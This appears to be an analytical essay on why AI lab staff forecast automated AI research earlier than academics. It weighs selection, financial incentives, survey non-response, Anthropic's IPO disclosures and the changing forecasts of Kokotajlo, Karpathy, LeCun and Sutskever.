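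Early predicted dates seem to be associated with belonging to a group that focuses on AGI, rather than with working for a company. Frontier labs say openly that they are trying to build AGI, so their researchers probably resemble attendees of the AGI conferences more than industry researchers in general.

If that is right, the 2018 difference roughly indicates how much selection could explain. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI in 18 years. Halving that wait would move their forecast to about 2033, so selection would explain about nine of the 15 years between their forecast and Amodei's.

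That estimate could be too high, because people at an AGI conference may also know more about AGI or have persuaded one another. AI Impacts found a similar gap of about two decades in an older collection of predictions, and says expertise is hard to rule out as the cause. It also mentions wishful thinking and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. The estimate could also be too low, because founding an AGI company takes more conviction than attending a conference.

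### Who moves from universities to companies

Selection can have a large effect only if many researchers move to industry, and the available figures suggest that many do. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites another, based on publication records, that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry.

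The most detailed data come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched the papers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. By 2021, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers, and 6.6% of those under 40, were leaving for industry each year. The median age of AI researchers was 37 in industry and 42 in universities.

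Pay is an obvious reason to leave academia. Researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more, relative to similar researchers who moved between universities. The gap was much larger for the top 1%, who earned about $1.9 million in industry in 2021 and $392,000 in academia.

High pay could make beliefs about progress matter less in who joins the labs, because someone who expects automation in 30 years might still accept a 63% raise. But labs also pay partly in shares, which seem more valuable to someone who thinks the company is about to automate research.

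These data cover movers' ages, pay, papers and patents, and other researchers have counted citations, but none of this shows what movers believed about AI before they left. The employment records also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside the universities as industry, including hospitals and banks. The figures show that enough researchers move for selection to have an effect, and that age and money influence who moves, but they can't show whether beliefs about AI do too.

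### Who is missing from the surveys

Selection could also distort the survey results if believers in fast progress leave for the labs and some of them drop out of the surveyed population. AI Impacts surveys only recently published researchers, and those who join companies often stop publishing. Three years after joining a company, researchers were 30 percentage points less likely to publish in a given year than similar researchers who had moved between universities.

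In the example, losing the researchers who join labs hardly changes the academics' average answer, because the joiners are a small group. The average wait was 14.5 years among all 100 researchers, 7.4 among the joiners and 15.8 among those who stayed. AI Impacts also says that most of the bias should be in the smaller group.

That stops being true when most people leave. If the joining chances were 90%, 70% and 50%, 70 of the 100 would go, the same share as new doctorates who go into industry, and the average among the remaining 30 would be 18.8 years. But most industry jobs aren't at frontier labs, and a belief in early automation is unlikely to affect whether someone takes a job at a bank.

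Non-response is a bigger worry, because most people ignore these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, and the rate in the latest round was about 10%. AI Impacts paid participants and avoided hinting at the subject in the invitation, so that interest in AI's future would have less effect on who replied. It looked for response bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample.

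Some bias could still have gone unnoticed. If a fifth of respondents agree with the labs' dates, but they were half as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is a third, which is substantially higher but still a minority.

Zhang and colleagues compared the people who answered their 2019 survey with the 80% who didn't. Respondents were more likely to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Neither working in academia nor citation count predicted a person's forecast, so these differences probably had little effect on the result.

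Expert panels also select for people willing to keep answering questions. LEAP's experts may be unusually interested in forecasting, or unusually cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters provide a partial check. They qualified through their forecasting records, yet their median date for AGI was only three years from the experts'. If the experts' late date came mainly from how LEAP recruited them, the superforecasters would probably have disagreed with them more.

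People who expect advanced AI soon are also more likely to say so publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical writers of books about the year 2050, each of whom expects advanced AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. Someone who read all ten books would find five forecasts, centred on the 2020s, although the ten writers' median is 2050. Lab staff may be similar, since a researcher who expects to lose her job to AI in 2028 has more reason to write about it than one who expects to keep hers until 2045.

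### Telling selection from influence

People's forecasts can also change after they join. A new employee hears colleagues discuss automated research at lunch, sees managers plan for it, and may feel foolish saying it is 20 years away. In a university department, people may instead feel pressure to give later dates. A single survey can't distinguish this influence from selection. A lab could hire 15 people whose median forecast is 12 years, the same as the field's, and end up with a median of 4 because those who expected it early persuaded the rest.

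To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after they move. Akcigit and colleagues' method would suit this well. To see how joining a company affects publishing, they compared people who left for industry with people of similar age, in the same field, who moved between universities in the same year. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so a general willingness to move couldn't explain the difference. For forecasts, the calculation would be:

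selection = gap between the groups before the move

effect of the lab = joiners' shift after the move − university movers' shift

For example, future lab staff might expect automated AI research in 2034 when asked before they move and in 2030 when asked two years later, while people moving between universities go from 2038 to 2036. Selection accounts for the four-year gap before the move. The lab joiners then shift their date four years earlier, but the university group shifts two years earlier without joining a lab, so the lab accounts for only two years of the joiners' shift. The final gap of six years is the four years from selection plus the two from the lab.

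The first interview would have to come early, ideally before anyone applied. Otherwise, if a student came to expect fast progress in March and applied to a lab in April for that reason, it might look as if the lab had persuaded her.

Zhang and colleagues did part of this test by going back to the 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey and matching 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change wasn't statistically significant. They didn't analyse job moves, and their sample was too small to do so. Even if all 49 had been American academics, only about five would have moved to industry between the two surveys, and few of those to a frontier lab.

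A full version would need a much bigger sample. If a tenth of academics' moves to industry were to frontier labs, following 10,000 academics would yield about 34 new lab employees a year. It would be cheaper to recruit people who already had offers and compare those who accepted with those who declined, although some would have changed their views on AI progress before the first interview. An outside organisation should ask the questions, because applicants might tell a lab what they think it wants to hear.

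The effect of the lab would still combine influence with information, since new staff hear their colleagues' opinions and see unreleased models at the same time. A study could separate the two by including employees such as accountants and recruiters, who have lunch with the researchers but don't see their data. If these employees' forecast dates moved as much as the researchers' did, the shift would probably be due mostly to colleagues' opinions.

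### Why the joiners might still be right

Finding that lab staff believed in fast progress before they joined wouldn't show that they were wrong. Some may have joined because they noticed early how quickly models were improving and judged the evidence better than their colleagues. If so, the labs have selected for good judgement as well as optimism. 80,000 Hours describes lab leaders as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", but also counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. The researchers who stayed in academia are also a selected group, and some may have stayed because they underestimated the technology.

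Selection changes how much an outsider should learn from the labs' agreement. In the example, ten of the people inside expect automation in 4 years, but they already held that view before they joined, when they were among the original 100, for reasons that everyone else could examine. An outsider who had already counted their views shouldn't count them again just because they now work at a lab.

An outsider who knew the joining rates could correct for the selection by dividing the number of joiners in each group by that group's chance of joining. This gives 10 / 0.4 = 25, 5 / 0.1 = 50 and 0.5 / 0.02 = 25, which are the original 100 researchers, with a median of 12 years. That median is the best summary of what the whole group thought, but it isn't necessarily correct. If automated research arrives in 4 years, the 25 researchers who expected it early will have been right, including the 15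 who never joined a lab.

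## Testing for commercial and professional incentives

Lab leaders gain when other people expect fast progress, which could affect their forecasts in three ways. Suppose a chief executive's honest estimate is that AI will automate AI research in 2032.

- She could say 2028 in public while still expecting 2032. This is deliberate exaggeration.
- She could talk herself into 2028 because so much depends on it. This is motivated belief, and she would be sincere.
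- She could give no date and publish only the results that make 2028 look likely. This is selective publication, and every number could be true.

Incentives could distort a researcher's public forecast in different ways, each of which calls for a different correction. If she is exaggerating, her private forecast is still useful. If incentives have biased her actual belief, she has no better forecast to reveal. If she is choosing which facts to publish, outsiders need to see the ones she left out.

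### Who gains from an early date

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Investors are more likely to cover the difference if they expect AI to do very valuable work soon.

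Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) was the largest ever. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), the offering and a private sale to business partners raised $107.3 billion. The shares sold for $83 in the IPO and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading.

A high share price gives the most freedom to Amodei and his six co-founders. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they keep control even if the company sells more stock.

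Ordinary staff gain too. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the offering made thousands of employees millionaires. A researcher with $2 million in shares gains $200,000 if the price rises by 10%. What she tells a journalist is unlikely to move the price, so she has little reason to lie about her forecast, but she does have a reason to hope it's right. Leaders are therefore the most likely to exaggerate deliberately, while motivated belief could affect anyone who owns shares.

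Early forecasts can also help a lab hire people who want to be there when AI research is automated, and they give governments a reason to listen to the lab's leaders. They have drawbacks too. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) lists political backlash against Anthropic's public positions on AI safety among the risks the company disclosed to investors.

The three mechanisms predict different things.

| Mechanism | Public and private views | Leaders and staff | Around fundraising |
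| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate exaggeration | Public dates are earlier | Leaders give earlier dates | Dates move closer |
| Motivated belief | The dates match | Dates are similar among people with similar stakes | Little change |
| Selective publication | Unpublished evidence is less impressive | Staff who see all the data are less impressed than the public | Favourable results appear |

### What lab researchers say anonymously

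In anonymous interviews by Field and colleagues, most of the seven lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research. If early dates were mainly a story for investors, lab researchers should sound more cautious when nobody can identify them. All seven also described regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. A company that used the idea only for publicity would have little reason to discuss it internally.

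The interviews can rule out only a large exaggeration, though, because a leader who says 2028 and a researcher who privately expects 2032 could both describe the path as clear. All seven interviewees were research scientists, so the interviews don't show what chief executives believe in private. Anonymity also doesn't remove motivated belief, because a researcher's shares are worth the same whether or not she is named.

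China offers a rough comparison. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that AI companies there "just want to use AI to make some money" and don't think much about AI taking over the world. Participants who knew Chinese research communities said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. If these accounts are right, wanting to make money from AI isn't enough to make researchers forecast early automation. But Chinese companies may have less to gain from such forecasts if their investors care more about products.

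### Staff surveys with a reason to answer low

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports include surveys of its staff, which come closer to showing what employees think. In the best-documented survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research.

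Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely" (a chance below 50%). Anthropic then messaged those five and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, although one never directly answered the question.

These employees had reasons to make the model sound *less* capable. The survey's introduction described it as a main input in deciding whether Anthropic should apply a stricter tier of its safety policy. The key question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this wording may have pushed answers down. It adds that following up only with people who gave high answers could have had the same effect, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

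The survey is a poor test of whether staff oversell their models, because overselling would have been inconvenient. Taken at face value, the answers show that between zero and five of the 16 respondents, less than a third, thought replacement was at least 50% likely.

Staff were more hopeful about a later model, Claude Mythos. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz describes a survey that asked what the model could already do and what it would probably do within three months. He found an "extreme gap" between the two sets of answers. Most respondents still didn't expect it to fully replace an entry-level researcher, but they were nearly evenly split on week-long tasks with unclear instructions.

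Employees might expect much more from the next three months than from the present because they sincerely believe progress is fast, or because of wishful thinking. Anthropic could easily test which by asking the same employees three months later whether the model had done what they expected.

Neither survey shows whether leaders give earlier dates than staff. Both covered one existing model over three months, while OpenAI's target and Jack Clark's forecast concern models that companies would build over the following two years. To find out, an outside organisation would have to survey employees anonymously about when they expect a successor model to be built with no human involvement, and compare their median answer with Clark's forecast.

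### Did the forecasts follow the money?

The months before Anthropic's IPO allow a rough test of whether bold statements cluster around fundraising. The company announced a $965 billion valuation in May 2026 after a funding round. In June, it filed a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement US companies must submit before a public share sale (Michael Parekh, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). It filed the public version on 26 October.

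| 2026 | Financing | What Anthropic or its leaders said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | $965 billion valuation | Clark gives a successor built without people about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| June | Confidential draft S-1 | AI could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027, if the trend holds |
| August | None | AI has "not yet" doubled the pace of research |
| September | None | Claude "leads" 26% of research and development; Amodei calls for slower progress |
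| October | Public S-1 | Automating AI research is central to the business plan |
| November | Share sale | The next models may soon cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration |

Three of these statements made automation look close and didn't come from the share filings themselves: Clark's forecast, the June extrapolation and the 26% figure. Two of the three appeared in a month with a financing event, which could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic had such an event in four of the seven months from May to November, so if the three statements had fallen in random months, there would have been a 61% chance of at least two appearing in a month with a financing event.

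The test is weak because labs are nearly always raising money. A better one would follow one person's date for one milestone over several years. The closest example is OpenAI's March 2028 target. Parekh expects the company to list its shares next year, but the target hasn't moved earlier as the listing approaches. However, OpenAI made the milestone easier by adding human supervision to its description, and a company can keep an impressive date by relaxing the milestone in this way.

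Anthropic made the November statement directly to investors, adding to its S-1 share filing on 2 November that it might soon reach the point its safety policy describes as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* notes that the company based this on its expectations for future models and had not found that any current model had reached that point. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), sceptics point out that a share filing is publicity as well as disclosure.

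But the passage looks more like a legal precaution than a sales pitch. US investors can sue over important facts that a company misstates or leaves out of a registration statement, and only three days later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic also admitted in the passage that it had been slow to notice a large acceleration in the past, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to include.

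The rest of the filing also supports the sceptics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. Investors are therefore paying partly for automated AI research, which gives every shareholder a financial reason to believe in it.

Employees' stock sales may eventually provide some evidence of whether they believe the forecasts. Existing shareholders sold only $1.96 billion of the $81.34 billion of stock in Anthropic's public offering, or 2.4%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. People who knew that the forecasts were hype would want to sell more than that. However, existing shareholders can't yet sell as much as they might like, because restrictions on many shares end in stages around the company's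 first earnings reports. Even after the restrictions end, an employee with nearly all her wealth in one company would be wise to sell some of her stock, whether or not she believed the forecasts for 2028.

### What the labs left out

Selective publication is easiest to test when someone can see the unpublished material. METR saw material that Anthropic had left out of its August risk report, including a central estimate just short of a doubling. The omitted material made progress look faster than the published report did.

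Anthropic's safety policy would require the company to take extra precautions if AI produced a sustained twofold acceleration. Anthropic therefore has a reason to be conservative in its claims about the present, even if it gains from optimism about the future. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it denied that AI had produced such an acceleration. A company whose only aim was hype would have claimed that it had. But an honest company close to that threshold would say much the same as Anthropic did, and so would one that wanted investors to think automation was near and its safety reviewers to think it hadn't arrived.

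A company's control over outside reviews also matters. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of the February risk report, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. In November, Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, so readers can't know what conclusion that evidence supported.

OpenAI's latest report is harder to explain as selective publication. Mother Jones describes the report's data as richer than METR's and its conclusion as much more modest. On a measure similar to the one behind METR's main result, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. If the company were choosing facts to make automation look close, it would have had an obvious reason to omit that result, especially two weeks after its main rival appeared to have doubled its speed.

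### Warnings as evidence of sincerity

Lab leaders promise fast progress, but they also ask for it to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June Anthropic wanted labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. In September, Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow development.

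The signatories appear to be arguing against their own interests, since a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. There are also so many signatures that it would be hard to explain them all as one company's publicity. But signing doesn't show that a person expects fast progress soon, because someone can fear it and still think it is 15 years away.

Critics reply that a company that warns its product is dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Rules written for dangerous AI might also burden smaller competitors more than the company that proposed them.

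If warnings were mainly advertising, Anthropic should have made them most prominent when it addressed investors. The evidence is mixed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors were attracted by the capability and would rather have heard less about the danger.

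The critics have a stronger case when they say that companies have given up little by calling for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, less than two months after Amodei's essay. A company loses little by asking everyone to slow down unless everyone agrees, in which case its rivals lose time too. OpenAI gave up more when it paused part of its training for two weeks, but the pause followed a serious security incident, so it is better evidence that the company took the incident seriously than that it believes its 2028 date.

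The warnings are evidence against the idea that leaders privately expect little to happen, but they are much weaker evidence against the possibility that a leader who says 2028 privately expects 2032.

### What stock analysts show about incentives

Financial researchers have measured this kind of bias in stock analysts, who forecast companies' results and advise investors which shares to buy. Some analysts work for a bank that earns fees from a company they cover, for example by underwriting (arranging and selling) its new shares, while others cover the same company without that connection. Comparing the two groups gives a much cleaner test than anything available for AI forecasts, because both groups judge the same company and its results arrive within a year or two.

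Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that analysts at the underwriting banks gave more favourable recommendations and higher long-run growth forecasts, but their near-term earnings forecasts were not generally higher.

An earnings forecast has a date and a number, so everyone can soon see whether it was wrong. Forecasts of long-run growth leave more room for optimism and take longer to check. If the same is true of lab staff's forecasts, their incentives should affect a prediction of "AGI within a few years" more than a prediction of next quarter's benchmark scores. Accurate short-term forecasts would then be weak evidence that a lab's long-term ones are unbiased.

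In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that had recently gone public. They found that shares recommended by the underwriters' own analysts did worse than shares recommended by other analysts, and that investors had not fully allowed for the bias. So people may not discount a forecast enough even when they know the forecaster has a conflict of interest.

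The analyst studies don't show which mechanism was at work. An analyst might have made her recommendation more favorable to please the bank she worked for, or persuaded herself that the bank's client was a good investment. The client might also have hired the bank because its analyst already liked the company, which would be selection again.

The size of analysts' bias does not carry over to lab leaders either. Lab leaders have far more at stake than analysts, but they also know more about their companies and can help make their forecasts come true.

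### Academics have incentives too

Professors have reputations and careers to protect, even though they don't own shares in the labs. Field and colleagues trace academic scepticism partly to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards people for finding faults. A professor who wrongly predicts automated research in 2028 may look foolish for years, whereas one who predicts 2045 and sees it happen in 2028 will have made the same mistake as many colleagues.

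If academics privately expect automation sooner than they admit, their survey answers should show it. AI Impacts pools its respondents' answers, so no one risks ridicule for giving an early date, yet the pooled forecast still didn't reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task until 2042. Fear of embarrassment is therefore a poor explanation for academics' survey answers, though it may explain what they say at conferences.

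Motivated belief is more plausible. In six of Field and colleagues' interviews, people worried about the loss of jobs or human relevance. One professor said, "You become irrelevant." Someone who has spent 20 years learning to judge research ideas may not want to believe that a machine will soon do it better. That might be why AI Impacts' respondents so often put computer and mathematical work, which is close to their own, among the last to be automated. Another possible explanation is that they knew the difficult parts of that work better than the difficult parts of other jobs, such as nursing.

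Automated AI research threatens the jobs of lab researchers as well as academics, and lab researchers expect it sooner. But a researcher with several million dollars in shares can probably accept that prospect more easily than a PhD student who is about to look for her first job.

Selective publication could also make academics look more sceptical than they are, because a paper that finds a flaw in a famous claim about AI is easier to publish than one reporting that the claim seems about right. But universities also reward exciting results, and some professors work with the labs, so academic incentives don't all favour later dates.

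Even a weak bias among academics could move their dates more than a strong one at the labs, because the academics' dates are further away. Suppose incentives had halved the wait that OpenAI announced in September 2026, making it 18 months and the date March 2028. The unbiased wait would be 36 months, and the date would move to September 2029. Now suppose professional caution had doubled the surveyed researchers' wait for machines that can do every task, making it 18 years. The unbiased wait would be nine years, and their date would move from 2042 to about 2033.

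Correcting for hype alone can't close most of the gap between the two groups' dates. If OpenAI privately expected to need three times as long as it says, its date would be March 2031, still 19 years before the LEAP experts' median for AGI. Nobody has shown that incentives distort either group's dates by close to a factor of two.

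## Using disagreement among current and former staff

People who leave a frontier lab keep the beliefs that drew them there, but they lose access to its unreleased models and often some of their financial interest in its success. Their later forecasts are therefore a rough test of why lab staff expect automated research so soon.

Suppose a researcher's median forecast for automated AI research is 2028 on the day she leaves a lab, while similar researchers outside the labs say 2036. If she still says 2028 two years later, inside information and money probably weren't keeping her date early. If she says 2034 by then, one of them may have been, though we can't tell which from the change alone. But if the outsiders' date also moved over those two years, from 2036 to 2042, leaving the lab probably had nothing to do with her change.

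Leaving a lab doesn't always end a person's financial interest in what others expect of AI progress. A former employee who keeps her shares still gains when investors expect fast progress, and one who founds a company around a different approach gains when people think the old approach will fail. Some people also quit because progress frightens them, and others because they think the lab is on the wrong track. Former staff who speak publicly may therefore hold stronger views, in both directions, than the colleagues who stayed.

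Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought both companies were acting irresponsibly. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, these leaders understate their beliefs in public rather than exaggerate them. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, so he has little financial reason to talk up the company. But Coxon was describing fear of disaster by the end of the decade, not predicting when AI research will be automated, and he may remember the frightened conversations best because he resigned over danger.

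### Daniel Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

Kokotajlo is the most useful case because his forecasts cover the years before, during and after his time at a lab. The table comes mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Position | Median for AGI | Reason for the change |
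| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Before OpenAI | About 2070 | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | Before OpenAI | About 2050 | None recorded |
| August 2021 | Before OpenAI | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | At OpenAI | 2027 | None recorded |
| January 2025 | Left in mid-2024 | 2027 | No change |
| February 2025 | Former staff | 2028 | A new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
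| August 2025 | Former staff | End of 2029 | Agreed with the direction of another forecaster's argument |
| November 2025 | Former staff | About 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | Former staff | December 2030 | None recorded; a new forecasting model had just come out |
| April 2026 | Former staff | About mid-2029 | Coding agents had improved faster than expected |

The first two dates are rough, because the AI Futures Project inferred them from the chance he gave AI of matching people by 2040. Even so, before he joined OpenAI, his median had already shifted about 40 years earlier, and it shifted only two years earlier around the time he joined. Inside information and company shares can't explain the first shift, so he is a clear example of someone who believed in fast progress before a lab hired him.

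OpenAI didn't use Kokotajlo's early date as publicity either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped with the scenario, he was limited in how far he could speculate in public while he worked there. He had promised to extend an earlier forecast to 2027 and beyond, but the sequel appeared only after he left.

That sequel was *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, as his co-author Eli Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median was a year later.

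He said the main reason for that first delay was an argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo suspected he found this convincing partly because gains from pre-training had slowed. In August 2025 he moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. By November he thought events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario.

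The next month, the project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, but they compared different kinds of date. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year, while his median was later because he also gave some weight to much later years. His median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. That is still a large change for someone with such short timelines. By January 2026 he expected to wait nearly five years for AGI, twice as long as he had expected a year earlier.

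Kokotajlo reversed direction in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

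Lowering that requirement removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. If the doubling time stays constant, roughly a third of his change in April therefore came from his impression of one model. But anyone could use that model, and METR's measurements were public too.

Lifland is a useful comparison because he came to the project from forecasting rather than from a frontier lab. Between April 2025 and January 2026, he moved his AGI median from 2031 to the start of 2035, a bigger delay than Kokotajlo's. In April 2026 he moved his automated-coder median earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030, as Kokotajlo did by about the same amount. If Kokotajlo's date had moved later because he no longer had OpenAI's data or salary, Lifland's shouldn't have moved later too. The two men work together and share a model, so their forecasts aren't independent, but public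 evidence and their reading of it probably caused both to change.

Colleagues can influence forecasts outside the labs as well. Lifland says he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Three years earlier, he had discounted early dates because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to become interested in AI safety.

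The AI Futures Project also considered what lab researchers were saying. Some lab researchers it respects expected automated AI research sooner than the project did, and they said so in private as well as in public, which is evidence against deliberate exaggeration. The project gave these claims little weight because many other researchers have longer timelines.

To illustrate its reasoning, suppose a forecaster gives automated coding a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. The labs employ thousands of people, so some of them will probably predict it whether or not it is coming. Say the chance that some do is 99% if it is coming and 90% if it isn't. Hearing such predictions should then raise the forecast only to 52%, while hearing none should cut it to 9%.

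By August 2026, Kokotajlo had again moved his dates slightly earlier, and extrapolations from time horizons, revenue and uplift in coding gave him similar answers. By then the project had also made its forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown. In response to METR's November report, both men moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027.

### Andrej Karpathy changed his mind, then joined a lab

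Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, led AI work at Tesla, returned to OpenAI and left again in 2024. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. That milestone is broader than automating AI research. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and said his ten-year estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions come true or fail.

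He listed abilities that agents lacked, including using a computer well and remembering what someone had told them. He had also just written a program to train a small chatbot, and coding models had helped little. For example, he had built his own method for synchronizing eight chips during training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

When Patel asked what this meant for an *AI 2027*-style explosion, Karpathy agreed that it was part of why his timelines were longer. AI was weakest at code that nobody had written before, which is the kind a lab needs to invent a better model. He also criticised reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training reinforces everything it did in the successful attempts, including the mistakes. He thought the field needed perhaps three to five more major improvements to its training methods.

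Karpathy wondered whether companies were exaggerating because they were "trying to fundraise". But he admitted that labs are fairly closed and that he didn't know what they were doing.

But two months later, on 26 December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and might be ten times as powerful if he used the new tools properly (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood among programmers to Claude Opus 4.5 (2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). He adds that there had been no visible progress on supposed obstacles such as continual learning (an AI's ability to keep learning while it is being used).

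Wiblin's explanation is that models had become less likely to fail at each step of a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes all 100 steps 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make an agent suddenly useful, even if it still can't learn on the job.

Karpathy's October view fits the information explanation, but only over a short period. Anthropic's staff were probably testing Opus 4.5 while he was calling agents' work "slop". He changed his mind about agents once he could use the current tools himself, without access to a lab.

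In March 2026 Karpathy ran an experiment in which an agent repeatedly adjusted the training code of a much smaller model. The agent wasn't improving itself (Fortune, 2026), but Karpathy predicted that every frontier lab would do something similar. In May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team. His new manager, Nick Joseph, said Karpathy would build a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*.

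Most of the visible change in Karpathy's views came five months before he joined Anthropic. A survey that counted him as an outsider in October 2025 and an insider in June 2026 would miss this, and might suggest that Anthropic had changed his mind. None of his later statements replaces his ten-year forecast with a new date, and someone can find agents extremely useful while still doubting that they will match a human employee soon.

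### Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever doubt the current methods

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to start a company. In September 2026 he was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has long argued that predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about the physical world to plan and act in it. The blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026) interprets his departure as a bet that the self-improvement loop will run into fundamental limits.

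He held this view while he worked at Meta, when he had access to its research and a financial interest in its success. So inside information and shares don't make everyone expect that today's methods will lead to human-level AI. Leaving gave him a new reason to criticise language models, since his company is pursuing an alternative, but he was already criticising them before he left.

LeCun's claim is about the method rather than the date. A language model that never learned to fold laundry could still run experiments and write training code, so he could be right even if OpenAI meets its March 2028 target.

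Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI able to learn as people do, and to become superhuman as a result, was five to 20 years away. That range, about 2030 to 2045, includes both Hassabis's dates and the 2042 date from AI Impacts.

According to biechi's summary in *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever's main argument is that models generalise much worse than people. A model can fix one bug in a program, introduce another, and then bring back the first when someone points out the second. A human programmer would usually learn from the correction. Sutskever thinks that adding data and compute drove progress from 2020 to 2025, and that the field now needs new ideas.

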